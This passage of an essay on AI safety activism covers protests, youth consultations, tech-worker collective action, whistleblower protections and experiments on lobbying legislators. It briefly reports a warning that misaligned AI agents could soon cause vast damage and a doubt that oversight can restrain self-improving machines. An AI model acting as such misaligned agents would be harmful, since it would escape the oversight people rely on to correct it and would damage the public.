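Others have gone further. Members of Stop AI, which wants a permanent ban on AI that surpasses people, have blocked the entrance to OpenAI's San Francisco offices, and police have arrested several of them. In September 2025 Guido Reichstadter went on hunger strike outside Anthropic's offices to demand that it stop racing to build more powerful AI. Michaël Trazzi did the same outside Google DeepMind, asking its chief executive to promise to stop releasing frontier models if the other companies did too. Neither company agreed.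 Amodei called for a slower pace a year later, but the events of that summer explain his timing better than the hunger strike does.

Young people have had a clearer success against data centres. The New Republic credits the Climate Revolution Action Network, a New Jersey group, with helping to get a planned data centre in New Brunswick cancelled. The group is now fighting another data centre, of roughly 400,000 square feet, in Kenilworth. At the University of Michigan, doctoral student Nathan Kim has been organising against a computing facility the university plans to build with Los Alamos National Laboratory.

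Campaigns against data centres suit newcomers because local officials make the decision and are easy to find. A few dozen residents can fill a council meeting, whereas a protest of the same size outside OpenAI barely disrupts the company. But a company that can't build in one town can look for another, and the models it trains there will be no safer. A local campaign affects the direction of AI only if so many towns refuse data centres that computing power becomes scarcer, or if it convinces national politicians that the industry is unpopular.

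### Do radicals help or hurt the moderates?

Encode's staff have to negotiate with the company whose lobby the students occupied, so the public's reaction to such protests matters to them. Sociologists use the term "radical flank effect" for how a movement's radicals affect support for its moderates. The radicals may make the whole cause look unreasonable, or they may make the moderates look sensible by comparison.

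In *Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions* (2022), Brent Simpson, Robb Willer and Matthew Feinberg tested whether radical groups affect support for moderate groups in the same movement. They ran two online experiments with 2,772 people in all, one about animal rights and the other about climate change. Participants in each experiment read about the same moderate group and a second group in the movement, whose demands and tactics were each either radical or moderate. People supported the moderate group more when the other group used radical tactics, such as property destruction or violence. They also saw the moderate group as less radical and identified with it more. Radical demands alone didn't have this effect.

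Radical protest can reduce support for the radicals themselves. In *The Activist's Dilemma* (2020), Feinberg, Willer and Chloe Kovacheff report six experiments in which people supported a movement less when its protests were more disruptive or harmful. The two sets of results are compatible if the public can tell the groups apart. Someone who hears about an "AI safety protest" and can't tell Encode from Stop AI may think worse of both.

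Some evidence comes from a real campaign. Markus Ostarek and three colleagues (2024) surveyed about 1,400 British people before and after the climate group Just Stop Oil disrupted London's orbital motorway for several days in November 2022. Support for Friends of the Earth, a moderate group that wasn't involved, rose from 50.3 to 52.9 percent, and the rise was larger among people who had become more aware of Just Stop Oil. The survey had no comparison group shielded from the news, so something else that month might explain part of the rise. An effect of two or three points is also small, though Friends of the Earth gained it without doing anything.

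If these results carry over to AI, PauseAI's lawful rallies should neither help nor hurt moderate groups much, because PauseAI's demands are radical but its tactics aren't. The sit-in at OpenAI broke the law, but it was peaceful and far milder than the tactics in the experiments, so its effect is hard to predict from them. The experiments don't justify violence either, since they measured what people thought of a moderate group after reading a short text and left out prosecutions, injuries and the fear that real attacks cause.

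Politicians do not necessarily react to protests as the public does. For *Demonstrating Power* (2017), Ruud Wouters and Stefaan Walgrave showed more than 200 Belgian national and regional politicians television news items about a demonstration. They had edited the items to vary how worthy, united, numerous and committed the protesters seemed, the four qualities that the sociologist Charles Tilly thought gave a protest its force. The politicians then said how important they found the issue, what position they took on it and what they planned to do.

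All three answers varied with the clip the politicians had watched, and the size and unity of the protest mattered most. Politicians' existing views strongly influenced their answers, but a bigger or more united protest moved opponents about as much as sympathisers. The study measured what politicians said straight after watching a clip, and those answers may not last until a vote.

By that standard, the sit-in was badly designed to persuade legislators. Getting arrested shows great commitment, but 30 people is a small number, and their list of complaints was too long to show much agreement about AI. An uneventful rally of 3,000 people with one demand would probably have impressed a senator more. Organisers may reasonably answer that 3,000 people don't turn up for a cause they haven't heard of, and that 13 arrests get into the news. This supports using confrontation early and sparingly, to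 recruit people for something larger.

Revanur's guess about OpenAI is also a radical flank argument, but about the effect on a company rather than on the public. If she is right, OpenAI became easier for moderates to deal with once it saw who might replace them. None of these experiments tests that, because none studied how the target of a protest decides whom to negotiate with. Negotiators have long used the threat of worse opponents, but it works only if moderates have something specific to offer, as Encode did with its bill.

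### Invitations to have a say

Governments, companies and charities also invite young people to give their views. *AI Is Changing Teens' Lives* (2026), by the high-school student Nico Fischer and the academics Harrison and Figueroa, argues that policies for young people fail unless young people help to design them. Young people can point out problems that officials might otherwise miss. A New York bill would make companion chatbots remind users that they are talking to a machine, but teenagers told the writers that these reminders are easy to ignore. They also expected many of their peers to get around a ban.

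It is harder to tell whether an invitation comes with any influence. The psychologist Roger Hart proposed a test in *Children's Participation* (1992), an essay for UNICEF. He adapted a ladder that Sherry Arnstein had drawn in 1969 to rank public consultations by how much power they gave citizens. Hart's has eight rungs, from the bottom up:

1. **Manipulation.** Adults use children to carry a message the children don't understand.
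2. **Decoration.** Children appear at an event but have no part in organising it.
3. **Tokenism.** Children seem to have a say but have little choice about the subject or how to speak about it.
4. **Assigned but informed.** Adults give children a role and explain what it is for.
5. **Consulted and informed.** Adults run the project, take children's opinions seriously and tell them what came of it.
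6. **Adult-initiated, with shared decisions.**
7. **Child-initiated and child-directed.**
8. **Child-initiated, with decisions shared with adults.**

Hart counted the first three rungs of his ladder of participation as no participation at all. He thought children should be able to choose to take part at the highest level they could manage, but he didn't think every project had to reach the top rung.

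In late July 2026, 98 teenagers from all 50 states spent a weekend in a replica of the US Senate chamber in Boston, drafting a model law on AI in schools. NPR's *Congress hasn't passed AI rules for schools* reports that their school leaders had chosen them. The hosts included the Edward M. Kennedy Institute, which owns the chamber; AASA, the school superintendents' association; and Day of AI, a nonprofit that teaches AI literacy. The students debated policies they had suggested beforehand in four subcommittees, then passed the Students First Act by 82 votes to 16.

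An early draft of the bill gave parents a complete veto over their children's use of AI at school. Many students objected that AI was here to stay and that they needed to learn to use it, and Tatiyana Reaves of North Carolina said a lot of adults don't know what AI is. Others asked how poor schools would pay for the lessons the bill required, so the students added federal funding. Ethan Liu of West Virginia had prepared a speech against the bill because parts of it contradicted each other, but he changed his vote when the organisers gave the students time to fix some of the contradictions. The final text bans AI in graded tests and requires school chatbots to alert staff when a student turns to them for emotional support.

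The weekend reaches the sixth rung of Hart's ladder, because adults chose the subject and the participants but the students decided what went in the bill. The ladder measures how adults and children share control of a project, not whether the project itself has any power. In this case, the 98 students had nearly full control of the bill, but it had no legal force.

The students' best chance of influence is through AASA, which plans to send the text to its 10,000 members. Many of these school leaders are writing AI rules now, so they have power over this subject that most members of Congress lack. If some of them adopt the students' rules and say so, the weekend will have changed real decisions. The students need to hear back for their participation to meet even the requirements of Hart's fifth rung.

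Young people at a meeting in Britain had already complained about this kind of silence. Wilton Park's *Young people's trust and participation* (2026) summarises three days of discussion in April between young people, officials, regulators, charities and technology companies. The young participants said that their involvement often felt tokenistic, Hart's word for the third rung. They were asked irrelevant or inappropriate questions in public forums. They wanted briefing papers before they spoke and proper meetings afterwards. They also said that organisers often invite the same few people, which puts pressure on them and narrows the range of views.

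One suggestion from the meeting was a funded board of young people from all parts of the UK and all income groups. This would deal with the narrow choice of guests. Broader membership wouldn't by itself give the board any power, and the summary proposes only "a clear avenue" into decisions. A stronger version would oblige ministers or companies to respond to the board's recommendations in writing and give reasons for any they reject.

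Larger assemblies can also widen the range of people consulted. In Canada, the youth assembly Gen(Z)AI brought together 100 people aged 17 to 23 for four forums, the first on chatbots (Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy, 2025). Mila, an AI research institute in Quebec, is a partner. Choosing participants well makes their recommendations more representative, but it doesn't make them harder for a government to ignore.

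Companies also hold consultations, which Revanur was suspicious of even before the subpoena. She told Quach in 2024 that Meta and OpenAI had been willing to talk, but that many companies engage "superficially" in private and then tell the public they are cooperating. A company benefits from being photographed with young critics whether or not it changes a product. Critics can protect themselves a little by asking beforehand which decision is still open, who will make it, and whether they may publish what they say.

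Encode gained more influence than any of these forums by choosing its own subject and finding a legislator who needed help with a bill. It comes closest of these cases to Hart's eighth rung, although by the time SB 53 passed, its leaders were adults and most of its volunteers had left.

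## The case for collective pressure and refusal by AI workers

The students who occupied OpenAI's lobby disrupted the company for an afternoon, but its engineers could do so for far longer because it can't train its models without them. AI companies depend on skilled people who are hard to replace, and some campaigners think those people should use that leverage by bargaining together over what a company builds, turning down particular projects, or leaving. Students can take part by refusing to apply for jobs at these companies.

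In 2019, DeepMind co-founder Demis Hassabis similarly advised AI researchers to "vote with their feet", because they were in short supply.

### Where the leverage comes from

In *Activism by the AI Community*, Belfield (2020) looks at six years of campaigning by researchers, engineers, academics and students. He credits its successes to a shared culture and a shortage of talent.

The culture came from a small field whose members went to the same conferences and signed the same open letters. Political scientists call such a group an epistemic community, a network of experts who agree on how their subject works, what counts as evidence and what policy should follow. Decision-makers are most likely to listen to these experts when the subject is new and the experts are united. In 2018, for example, 50 researchers announced a boycott of KAIST, a South Korean university, because one of its centres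 seemed to be developing autonomous weapons with an arms company. KAIST soon said it wouldn't work on such weapons.

The shortage of talent gave employees bargaining power, meaning they could harm a company if the two sides didn't agree, while avoiding or withstanding harm to themselves. Specialists with little experience could earn $300,000 to $500,000 a year, a sign that companies were competing for them. An AI company that loses its specialists can't keep operating with a minimal staff. Bad publicity can also hurt Google more than a firm like Palantir, which sells to a few large clients. But few tech workers belonged to a union, and confidentiality agreements kept many quiet even after they left.

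Belfield wasn't sure that either advantage would last. Universities were training more specialists, and a larger workforce that didn't come from the same small community might be less united. Estimates of the world's AI talent ranged from 22,400 to 300,000 people, so it wasn't clear how scarce they were. He also chose his cases as illustrations, and most had succeeded. His explanation fits them well, but he didn't test it on a fair sample of successes and failures.

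The strongest evidence of AI workers' power came later, in November 2023, and had little to do with caution. OpenAI's board dismissed Altman, saying he hadn't been consistently candid with it. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to follow him to Microsoft, which had offered them jobs. Within five days he was back, and most of the directors who had dismissed him were leaving the board. The employees, many of whom owned shares whose value was at stake, had overruled a nonprofit board whose duty was to OpenAI's mission rather than its investors. Workers can use their leverage for whatever most of them want, so anyone who hopes to use it for safety has to win over their colleagues first.

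### Google's staff and the military

In March 2018 Google's employees learned that the company was working on Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage. More than 3,000 signed an open letter in April, and in May Gizmodo reported that about a dozen had resigned. In June Google said it wouldn't renew the contract. It also published AI principles, promising not to build AI for weapons.

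The employees very probably caused this decision. Google had wanted the work, and leaked emails showed that some executives expected it to lead to much larger contracts. Belfield suggests that managers and the government thought they only needed each other's agreement, when in practice they also needed the staff's.

The victory was limited, however. The Pentagon carried on with other contractors, including Palantir. In February 2025, less than seven years after making them, Google dropped its promises on weapons and surveillance, arguing that democracies should lead in AI and that companies should help governments protect national security.

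Some Google staff recognised early on that they couldn't keep resisting objectionable projects alone. Later in 2018 they learned of Dragonfly, a secret project to build a censored search engine for China. Two anonymous employees wrote to colleagues that organising against each new project was "unsustainable ethics whack-a-mole".

A protest at Google in 2024 went much worse. Google and Amazon had a contract worth about $1.2 billion, Project Nimbus, to supply computing services to the Israeli government. In April, employees who wanted Google to withdraw held sit-ins at its offices in New York and Sunnyvale, California. Police arrested nine of them. Google dismissed 28 people the next day and, by the organisers' count, about 50 in all, and it kept the contract.

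One difference was the money at stake. Suppose, for illustration, that replacing a specialist costs Google $500,000. Maven was initially worth about $9 million to the company, so 18 resignations would have cost as much as the contract brought in. If Google and Amazon split Nimbus evenly, matching Google's share would take 1,200 resignations. This ignores Google's running costs and the larger contracts it hoped would follow Maven. The tactics differed too. The Nimbus protesters occupied an office, which gave Google a reason to dismiss people that a petition wouldn't have. By then the company had also made large layoffs, so it may have worried less about losing staff.

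Staff have kept writing letters since. Wilkins, in *Google Has a Major Problem With ICE*, reports that 200 DeepMind workers asked Google in 2024 to drop its military contracts, and that over 1,000 Google employees have now called on it to cut ties with the US immigration agencies. Those 1,000 are about half a percent of Google's workforce. Wilkins thinks that Google could easily afford to lose the agencies' money, but that it fears what the government might do to a company that dropped them on ethical grounds. If so, employees have to threaten Google with more harm than it expects from the government, which is much harder than outweighing the value of one contract. Reis (2025), in *AI Workers, Geopolitics, and Algorithmic Collective Action*, also sees signs that workers' resistance had weakened by then.

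In February 2026, the Pentagon punished Anthropic for refusing to let it use the company's models for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. It declared Anthropic a risk to the military's supply chain, a label normally meant for suppliers with ties to foreign adversaries, and Anthropic went to court. Meanwhile, hundreds of employees at Google and OpenAI signed the letter "We Will Not Be Divided", urging their own companies to refuse the same demands and warning that the Pentagon was relying on each company's fear that the others would give in.

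OpenAI reached its own agreement with the Pentagon almost at once. It said the deal contained similar limits, and a few days later it tightened the wording on surveillance after critics, including some of its own staff, objected. The letter didn't keep the companies united, but the later change suggests that employees still had some influence over the terms. The letter was also unusual in trying to organise workers across rival companies. A company that refuses alone can lose the work to a competitor, as Google lost Maven to Palantir, but if all the companies refuse, no competitor is left to take it.

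### "Pacing the Frontier"

Five months later, a much larger group of employees asked the government to help with the same problem of competition. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), published on 28 July, says the leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research. Progress might then outrun people's ability to understand or control the results. Every company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone, and the tools to slow everyone down together don't exist.

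The signatories therefore ask the US government to support an international effort to develop "the technical and governance tools needed to deliberately pace" automated AI development. They don't ask anyone to slow down yet. Some news reports missed this, including CNN's, headlined *Employees at the world’s biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (Hadas Gold, 2026).

The nonprofits Encode, which Revanur founded at 15, and Guidelight AI Standards helped organise the statement, according to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*. A copy of the list saved that evening, akrolsmir's *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), has 1,134 signatories, 267 of them anonymous. The number passed 1,200 the next day. The signatories include Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta's AI division.

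Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, reproduces a count by Andrew Trask of the share of each company's staff who signed on the first day:

| Company | Signatories | Staff, according to LinkedIn | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 546 | 5,567 | 9.8% |
| OpenAI | 350 | 10,473 | 3.3% |
| Google DeepMind and other Google signatories | 199 | 10,219 | 1.9% |

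The staff totals are rough and include people who don't work on models, but about half of the signatures came from the one company whose chief executive had signed, where signing was presumably easiest. It probably took more courage to sign at Meta, which declined to comment, or at Google, which said only that it was committed to developing AI safely.

Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the statement. Anthropic cited its own research on AI that improves itself. OpenAI said the world might at some point need to pace AI and that it hoped to contribute to work led by the US government.

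The signatories held different views. Danny Sawyer of Google called deliberate pacing extremely difficult and possibly more harmful than helpful, but he would rather have a plan than panic in a crisis. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote that humanity had to coordinate a slowdown to survive. John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI who now works at Thinking Machines, wanted the companies to start designing the tools without waiting for the government.

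The wording was loose enough to suit all the signatories, and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants development stopped, objected to that looseness. He compared the signatories to engineers who disagree about whether a bridge has a 2 to 20 percent chance of collapsing or a chance above 90 percent, and who then announce that it could do wonders for people's commutes. He also doubted that security measures or oversight would restrain machines that improve themselves. Mowshowitz agrees with much of this but thinks a blunter text would have lost important signatories. ControlAI was similarly warned that the word "extinction" would put MPs off, and the warning turned out to be wrong. But employees have more to lose than MPs do, so the organisers may have been right to choose looser wording.

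The statement made little use of the bargaining power that Belfield described. Nobody threatened to strike or resign, and several of the people with the most power to slow development had signed it. His other explanation fits better, because the signatories were recognised experts telling a government what they agreed on.

### What followed, and how much the letter caused

On 12 September Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*. Its title borrowed a phrase from the employees' statement, but Amodei went further and called on companies to slow down now. Anthropic could take the first of his three steps, the embedded evaluators, by itself. The second is for companies in democratic countries to agree on safety standards and limits on how fast they advance. The third is for their governments to seek an agreement with authoritarian states, including China. Amodei also wanted to keep restricting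 the chips China can buy, so that it couldn't use a slowdown to overtake. He warned that within six to twelve months misaligned AI agents might be able to do hundreds of billions of dollars' worth of damage, according to *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* in The Indian Express.

Altman, Hassabis and Musk backed the idea within hours. That month, in a letter released by the New York State Assembly (2026), the lead sponsors of what they called the three strongest state laws on frontier AI also urged the companies to immediately agree on a framework for pacing.

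Companies that agree to slow down together may break competition law, so Amodei asked the government for a limited exemption. Critics on both left and right distrusted this. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, accepts that an unrestrained race is dangerous but objects to letting the industry police itself, especially when led by a company that is ahead and preparing to go public. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* argues that the rules would burden new companies and protect established ones. An agreement among companies to develop more slowly is hard to tell from a cartel unless an outsider sets the terms, which is a good reason to involve the government, as the employees had asked.

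President Trump rejected a slowdown the day after the essay appeared, and on the Monday he wrote that the only safeguard the country needed was a strong leader, according to Reporter.gr's *Ο Τραμπ κόντρα στην έκκληση των ηγετών τεχνολογίας για επιβράδυνση της AI*, which draws on The Washington Post. That evening he phoned in to a live podcast recording and assured the audience that robots wouldn't take over.

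Trump's staff were divided. Hindustan Times' *Inside the White House Tussle to Sway Trump on AI* reports that his chief of staff, Susie Wiles, and the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, had been meeting other officials almost daily to discuss safeguards. The venture capitalist David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, argued for leaving the industry alone. Musk had publicly endorsed Amodei's essay, but he, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia had recently persuaded Trump to stall a plan for an industry-funded regulator.

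The White House signed a voluntary accord with six AI companies at the end of September, but it may also have been tightening its control over the officials most likely to do the technical work. According to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026), staff at the Commerce Department's centre for advanced AI standards, which is meant to be independent, were recently told to report informally to a White House office.

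China wasn't receptive either. Alberto notes in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that the state-run Global Times called Amodei's plan an attempt to hold back Chinese AI. Amodei's demand for chip restrictions made this an easy accusation.

It is hard to credit the employees' letter with much of this. OpenAI had disclosed the attack on Hugging Face only a week before the letter came out, and Altman was talking about that attack when he raised the idea of pacing on the day of the letter's release. Anthropic had said in June that the world should have the option to slow or pause AI, as Metz and Ghaffary report in *More than 1,100 workers of AI firms calls on US govt*. Hassabis had proposed a standards body in July. In his essay, Amodei attributes his change of mind to faster progress and the Hugging Face attack, not to the letter.

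The letter may still have helped in a way the attack couldn't, by showing people in the industry that their colleagues and rivals were worried too. Schulman signed it to create this common knowledge. An executive who knows that a rival's chief scientist wants the option to slow down has less reason to fear looking weak by saying the same. The letter also supplied the term "pacing," which sounded milder than "pause," and within two months Amodei, Altman and the state lawmakers were all using it. My best reading of the dates is that the attack made executives willing to talk about slowing down, and the letter made it easier for them to do so together.

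### Leaving

An employee whose objections have no effect can quit. The best-known departures came in May 2024, when Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike left OpenAI, where they had led the team working on how to control AI systems smarter than people. Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products", and OpenAI broke up the team. He joined Anthropic, a competitor, and *Pacing the Frontier* lists him as an Anthropic employee. As Hirschman would have predicted, OpenAI lost two of its most senior advocates for caution.

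Another departure that spring did change OpenAI's terms for departing employees. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left the company in April, refused to sign an agreement never to criticise it. He expected to lose shares that made up about 85 percent of his family's wealth. After Vox reported on the agreements in May, Altman apologised and said he hadn't known that OpenAI could take back shares this way. The company dropped the terms and released most former employees from them, and Kokotajlo kept his shares. In June he and 12 other current and former employees of AI companies published an open letter asking for the right to warn the public about dangers.

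He succeeded because the demand was narrow, the practice was embarrassing to defend, and OpenAI had little to lose by giving way. None of this would be true of a demand to stop training a model.

Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned in September 2026, warning that AI could kill everyone. NDTV reported that he left before his shares had vested and become his to keep. Alberto thinks his resignation brought worries about AI safety into the mainstream. Amodei's essay followed within days, but its stated reasons had been building all summer, and a single resignation is a small event compared with the Hugging Face attack. Still, giving up the shares made it harder to accuse Coxon of exaggerating the danger for money.

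For a junior employee, resigning probably has even less effect, since few reporters will take an interest and the company can fill the post. It may have more effect if several people leave together, or if the person has evidence that outsiders lack.

### Refusing to apply

Students have tried to combine their individual refusals into collective pressure. In 2019, more than a thousand students at over a dozen American universities pledged not to work for Palantir while it supplied the immigration authorities. In June 2024, Wired reported that more than 1,100 students and young workers had promised not to take jobs or internships at Google or Amazon until the companies gave up Project Nimbus. All three companies kept their contracts.

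A company loses nothing from a pledge if the people who sign it wouldn't have got a job there. Suppose Google would have hired 1 in 50 of the 1,100 signers. It would lose 22 recruits and could offer their places to plenty of other applicants. Those 22 people would be more likely to be heard if each turned down an actual offer and told the recruiter why.

There is some evidence that graduates can hurt a company by turning down its job offers. In 2019 CNBC, citing former recruiters, reported that the share of graduates from top universities who accepted Facebook's offers had fallen from 85 percent to between 35 and 55 percent after its privacy scandals. Facebook said the figures were wrong. If they were even roughly right, graduates acting separately hurt Facebook's recruitment more than any of the pledges appear to have done. But unlike people who sign a pledge, they didn't set a condition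 the company could meet.

Refusing also has a downside for the cause if the people who refuse are the ones who care most about safety, because the company then hires people who care less. This is the replaceability problem again, and it is most serious for pledges that cover every job at a company, including the safety jobs.

### Reporting a danger

An employee who finds something dangerous may want to report it without quitting. California's SB 53 has protected some of these employees since January 2026. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a federal bill that Senator Chuck Grassley and colleagues introduced in May 2025, would protect more, but Congress had passed no rules on AI by September 2026.

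| | SB 53 (in force) | AI Whistleblower Protection Act (proposed) |
|---|---|---|
| Who | Employees of frontier developers whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents | Current and former employees and contractors |
| What they can report | A specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of the law on frontier AI | Security flaws, breaches of federal law, or a failure to deal with a substantial and specific danger |
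| To whom | The state attorney general, a federal authority, a manager, or a colleague with power to investigate | Regulators, law enforcement, Congress, or a manager |
| If the company retaliates | The employee can sue, ask a court to stop the retaliation and recover legal fees | Reinstatement, double back pay and damages |

SB 53 also requires the largest developers to set up an anonymous reporting channel and send monthly updates to anyone who files a report. In court, an employee has to show only that the report contributed to the punishment. The company must then prove, to a high standard, that it would have punished the employee even without the report.

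That rule would matter in a case like Leopold Aschenbrenner's. He was in his early twenties when OpenAI dismissed him from its safety team in April 2024. He says he had angered managers by sending the board a memo about weak security. OpenAI says that wasn't the reason and accuses him of leaking information. With no such law in force, he had little chance of making the company prove its version.

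SB 53 has wide gaps that leave many early-career people unprotected. An ordinary engineer who comes across a hidden danger isn't covered, because finding dangers isn't part of the job. Contractors aren't covered either, including the evaluators who now work inside Anthropic. A risk counts as "catastrophic" only if it could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do over $1 billion of damage in a single incident. Neither the state law nor the federal bill protects someone who goes to a journalist or posts online.

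An older California law fills part of the gap by protecting any employee who reports a suspected breach of the law to a manager or a public body. SB 53 requires large developers to follow the safety plans they publish, so an engineer who sees the company ignoring its plan can report that as a breach of the law. An engineer who thinks the plan itself is reckless has much less protection.

Even with good legal protection, a court may take years to decide a case, while an employee on an H-1B work visa usually has 60 days after a dismissal to find another sponsor or leave the country. A junior employee in that position should talk to a lawyer before reporting anything, and should find out who else in the company has seen the same problem, because a group is harder to dismiss than one person.

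## Does contact without money change what lawmakers do?

An engineer at an AI company can refuse to work, but a student who writes to a legislator has only one vote and usually no money to give. García Martínez thinks a clear explanation is enough to persuade many lawmakers, while Revanur has seen sensible arguments lose to industry lobbyists.

ControlAI's record can't settle this question, because it covers only politicians who agreed to a meeting. A field experiment is a better test. Researchers randomly choose which lawmakers get a call, an email or a visit, then compare what the groups do. Choosing at random should make the groups alike in other ways.

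### Emails in New Hampshire and calls in Michigan

Daniel Bergan of Michigan State University ran the first of these trials with a coalition that wanted smoke-free workplaces in New Hampshire. *Experiments in Advocacy* (Magee, 2020) describes how Bergan randomly divided 120 of the state's legislators into two groups. The coalition's software sent supporters' emails to only one group, an average of three per legislator. *Seeking Policy Impact?* (Bergan, 2023) reports that the emails raised support on critical votes by about 20 percentage points.

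The true effect could be much smaller. If the groups were the same size and opinion was evenly split, a simple comparison of 120 people would have a margin of error of about 18 points, so the result would be consistent with a true effect of anywhere from 2 to 38 points. Small studies that find an effect also tend to exaggerate it, because researchers would miss a real effect of 5 points in a sample this size unless chance inflated it, and journals publish fewer studies that find nothing.

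For the second trial, reported in *Call Your Legislator* (2015), Bergan and Cole worked with a Michigan health alliance campaigning for a law against bullying in schools. A consulting firm phoned constituents, told them about the bill and offered to connect them to their legislator's office. The researchers randomly assigned the state's 148 legislators to receive about 22, 33 or 65 of these calls, or none. The calls raised the chance that a legislator would vote for the bill by about 12 percentage points.

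Extra calls made no detectable difference. Bergan, writing for a London School of Economics blog, suggests that state legislators hear from constituents so rarely that a handful of calls may be enough. The effect didn't seem to depend on a legislator's party or how close the last election had been, but a trial of 148 people could detect only large differences of that kind. The 12-point estimate is also uncertain. With four equal groups, the margin of error on a simple comparison could be as wide as 19 points, though the researchers narrowed it by adjusting for each legislator's voting record.

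Legislators may respond to calls because they often don't know what their voters want. For *Can learning constituency opinion affect how legislators vote?*, Butler and Nickerson surveyed 10,690 New Mexicans in 2008 about the governor's spending plans and gave a random half of the legislature the results for their own districts. Those legislators were much more likely to vote the way their constituents wanted. Sharing constituents' opinions helps a campaigner only if the constituents agree with the campaign.

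Experiments also support slower organising. In 15 communities in Minnesota and Wisconsin, organisers spent two and a half years and held 1,518 one-to-one meetings to make it harder for teenagers to get alcohol. Magee reports that police, shops and event organisers changed their practices. A later trial in the Cherokee Nation cut alcohol sales to young-looking buyers by 18 percentage points. These efforts targeted local institutions, so the results are more relevant to campaigns against a data centre than to campaigns over a bill on frontier models.

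### Lobbyists who changed nothing

*The Limits of Lobbying* (Camp, Schwam-Baird and Zelizer, 2023) reports four experiments in which people who lobbied as a job or for a cause gave randomly chosen state legislators expert information about proposals already before them.

| Place and year | Legislators | Lobbyist and method | Measure of support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Southeastern state, 2016 | 81 | A disabled veteran, in person | Co-sponsoring veterans' bills |
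| Northeastern state, 2016 | 210 | A college's own lobbyist, by email | Tweets for two education programmes |
| The same state, 2017 | 206 | The same lobbyist, by email and post | Tweets for the same programmes |
| The same state, 2018 | 196 | The president of a colleges' association, by email | Tweets for student aid |

None of the four lobbying efforts raised support. In the first three, legislators in the lobbied group backed the proposals 1 to 3 percentage points less often than the others, a gap too small to distinguish from zero. In the fourth, nobody in either group tweeted. Repeated lobbying didn't help either. After two rounds, 1.2 percent of legislators supported the college's programmes, compared with 2.4 percent after none.

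Tweets are a weak measure of support, since a legislator can support a programme without tweeting about it. In the second and third experiments, every legislator received a request to tweet but only some received the research, so these experiments tested the effect of the research, not the effect of the request.

The veteran's experiment matters more here because he was the most like an early-career campaigner. He had once been an intern in the legislature, wasn't highly paid for his lobbying, and knew his subject. He met 22 of the 24 legislators assigned to him, and had no measurable effect. But a staffer who worked for the legislature's Veterans' Caucus gave the same information to another random group, and their support rose by about 4 points. (The raw gap was over 10 points, but bills that were already popular had fallen to the staffer's group by chance.)

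That is the best experimental evidence for the view that lawmakers listen more to an adviser who works in the legislature than to a visitor. It comes from one staffer in one state, although an earlier trial with the same person found a similar effect. Legislators might also trust a fellow less if an outside foundation pays the fellow's salary.

Two other experiments that Camp and colleagues describe fit this pattern. Yan (2020) found that a phone call from an interest group's employee did not help the group's bill, but found some evidence that calls from constituents did. Grose and colleagues (2022) found that lobbyists could win legislators' public support by talking to their staff over dinner, but not in the capitol building.

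### What donors get

Donors get to see more senior people. *Campaign Contributions Facilitate Access to Congressional Officials* (Kalla and Broockman, 2016) reports an experiment with CREDO Action, a liberal campaign group that wanted Congress to ban a chemical. In the summer of 2013, the group asked 191 House offices, all from one party, to each meet about a dozen of its members from the district. All the prospective visitors had donated to political campaigns. Emails to 64 randomly chosen offices called them donors, while those to the other 127 called them constituents.

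| Most senior person the office offered | Described as constituents | Described as donors | Probability of so large a gap by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Member of Congress | 2.4% | 7.8% | 7% |
| Chief of staff or above | 2.4% | 12.5% | 0.6% |
| Legislative director, deputy chief of staff or above | 5.5% | 18.8% | 0.5% |
| Legislative assistant, district director or above | 30.7% | 37.5% | 17% |
| Anyone at all | 43.3% | 48.4% | 26% |

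(The article's text gives 56.7 and 51.6 percent as the shares of offices that agreed to any meeting. Its own table shows that these are the shares that didn't.)

The groups labelled as donors were over three times as likely as those labelled as constituents to meet a senior official, but not clearly more likely to get a meeting at all. The numbers are small, since 12 of 64 offices offered donors someone senior and 7 of 127 did so for constituents, but a gap that large is unlikely to be due to chance.

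Kalla and Broockman couldn't tell whether the better meetings changed anything. Only nine legislators, an equal share of each group, co-sponsored the bill during the study, and the House never voted on it.

The experiment also doesn't show that donors matter more than constituents, because all the visitors lived in the district. Michelle Chin tested that by asking congressional staffers, 69 in one study and 96 in another, to fill in an imaginary diary. Magee reports that they favoured constituents and that a link to a political action committee didn't help. Staffers may be fairer in an exercise than on a busy day. Real offices don't treat all constituents alike. In a trial with 4,859 emails asking for help registering to vote, state legislators answered 60.5 percent of those signed Jake Mueller and 55.3 percent of those signed DeShawn Jackson.

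### Why the results differ

In the trials where contact changed votes, legislators received messages from constituents or facts about what constituents thought. Legislators can learn something about their voters from a constituent's call, whereas a lobbyist's research paper is about a policy and comes from someone who wants it to pass. A student is therefore in a better position writing to the legislator for their own district than to fifty legislators who don't represent them.

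This is discouraging for campaigners who brief politicians they can't vote for, as Wasil and ControlAI did, but it isn't conclusive. The lobbyists in the four experiments worked on bills that others had already largely written. Camp and colleagues think lobbying may have more effect earlier, when legislators are choosing subjects and drafting. ControlAI usually talks to politicians before there is a bill, about an issue most of them haven't considered.

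The type of bill also mattered. The Michigan bill got little news coverage, and the parties hadn't clearly taken sides on it, although some Republicans saw it as a way to promote gay rights. Bergan expects constituents to have less effect on well-known and polarised issues. Citizens Count's *Want to influence votes in the NH House?* found signs of this in New Hampshire, where online testimony may influence lesser-known or less partisan bills but seems to have no effect on most others. This is weaker evidence than a trial because people chose which bills to comment on.

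A caller has little chance of persuading a legislator with firm views. *When Do Legislators Represent Their Constituents?* (Matsusaka, 2025) compared 4,192 votes by state legislators with referendum results in their districts. The legislators voted with the local majority 66 percent of the time, and their own ideology explained their votes better than their constituents' opinions did.

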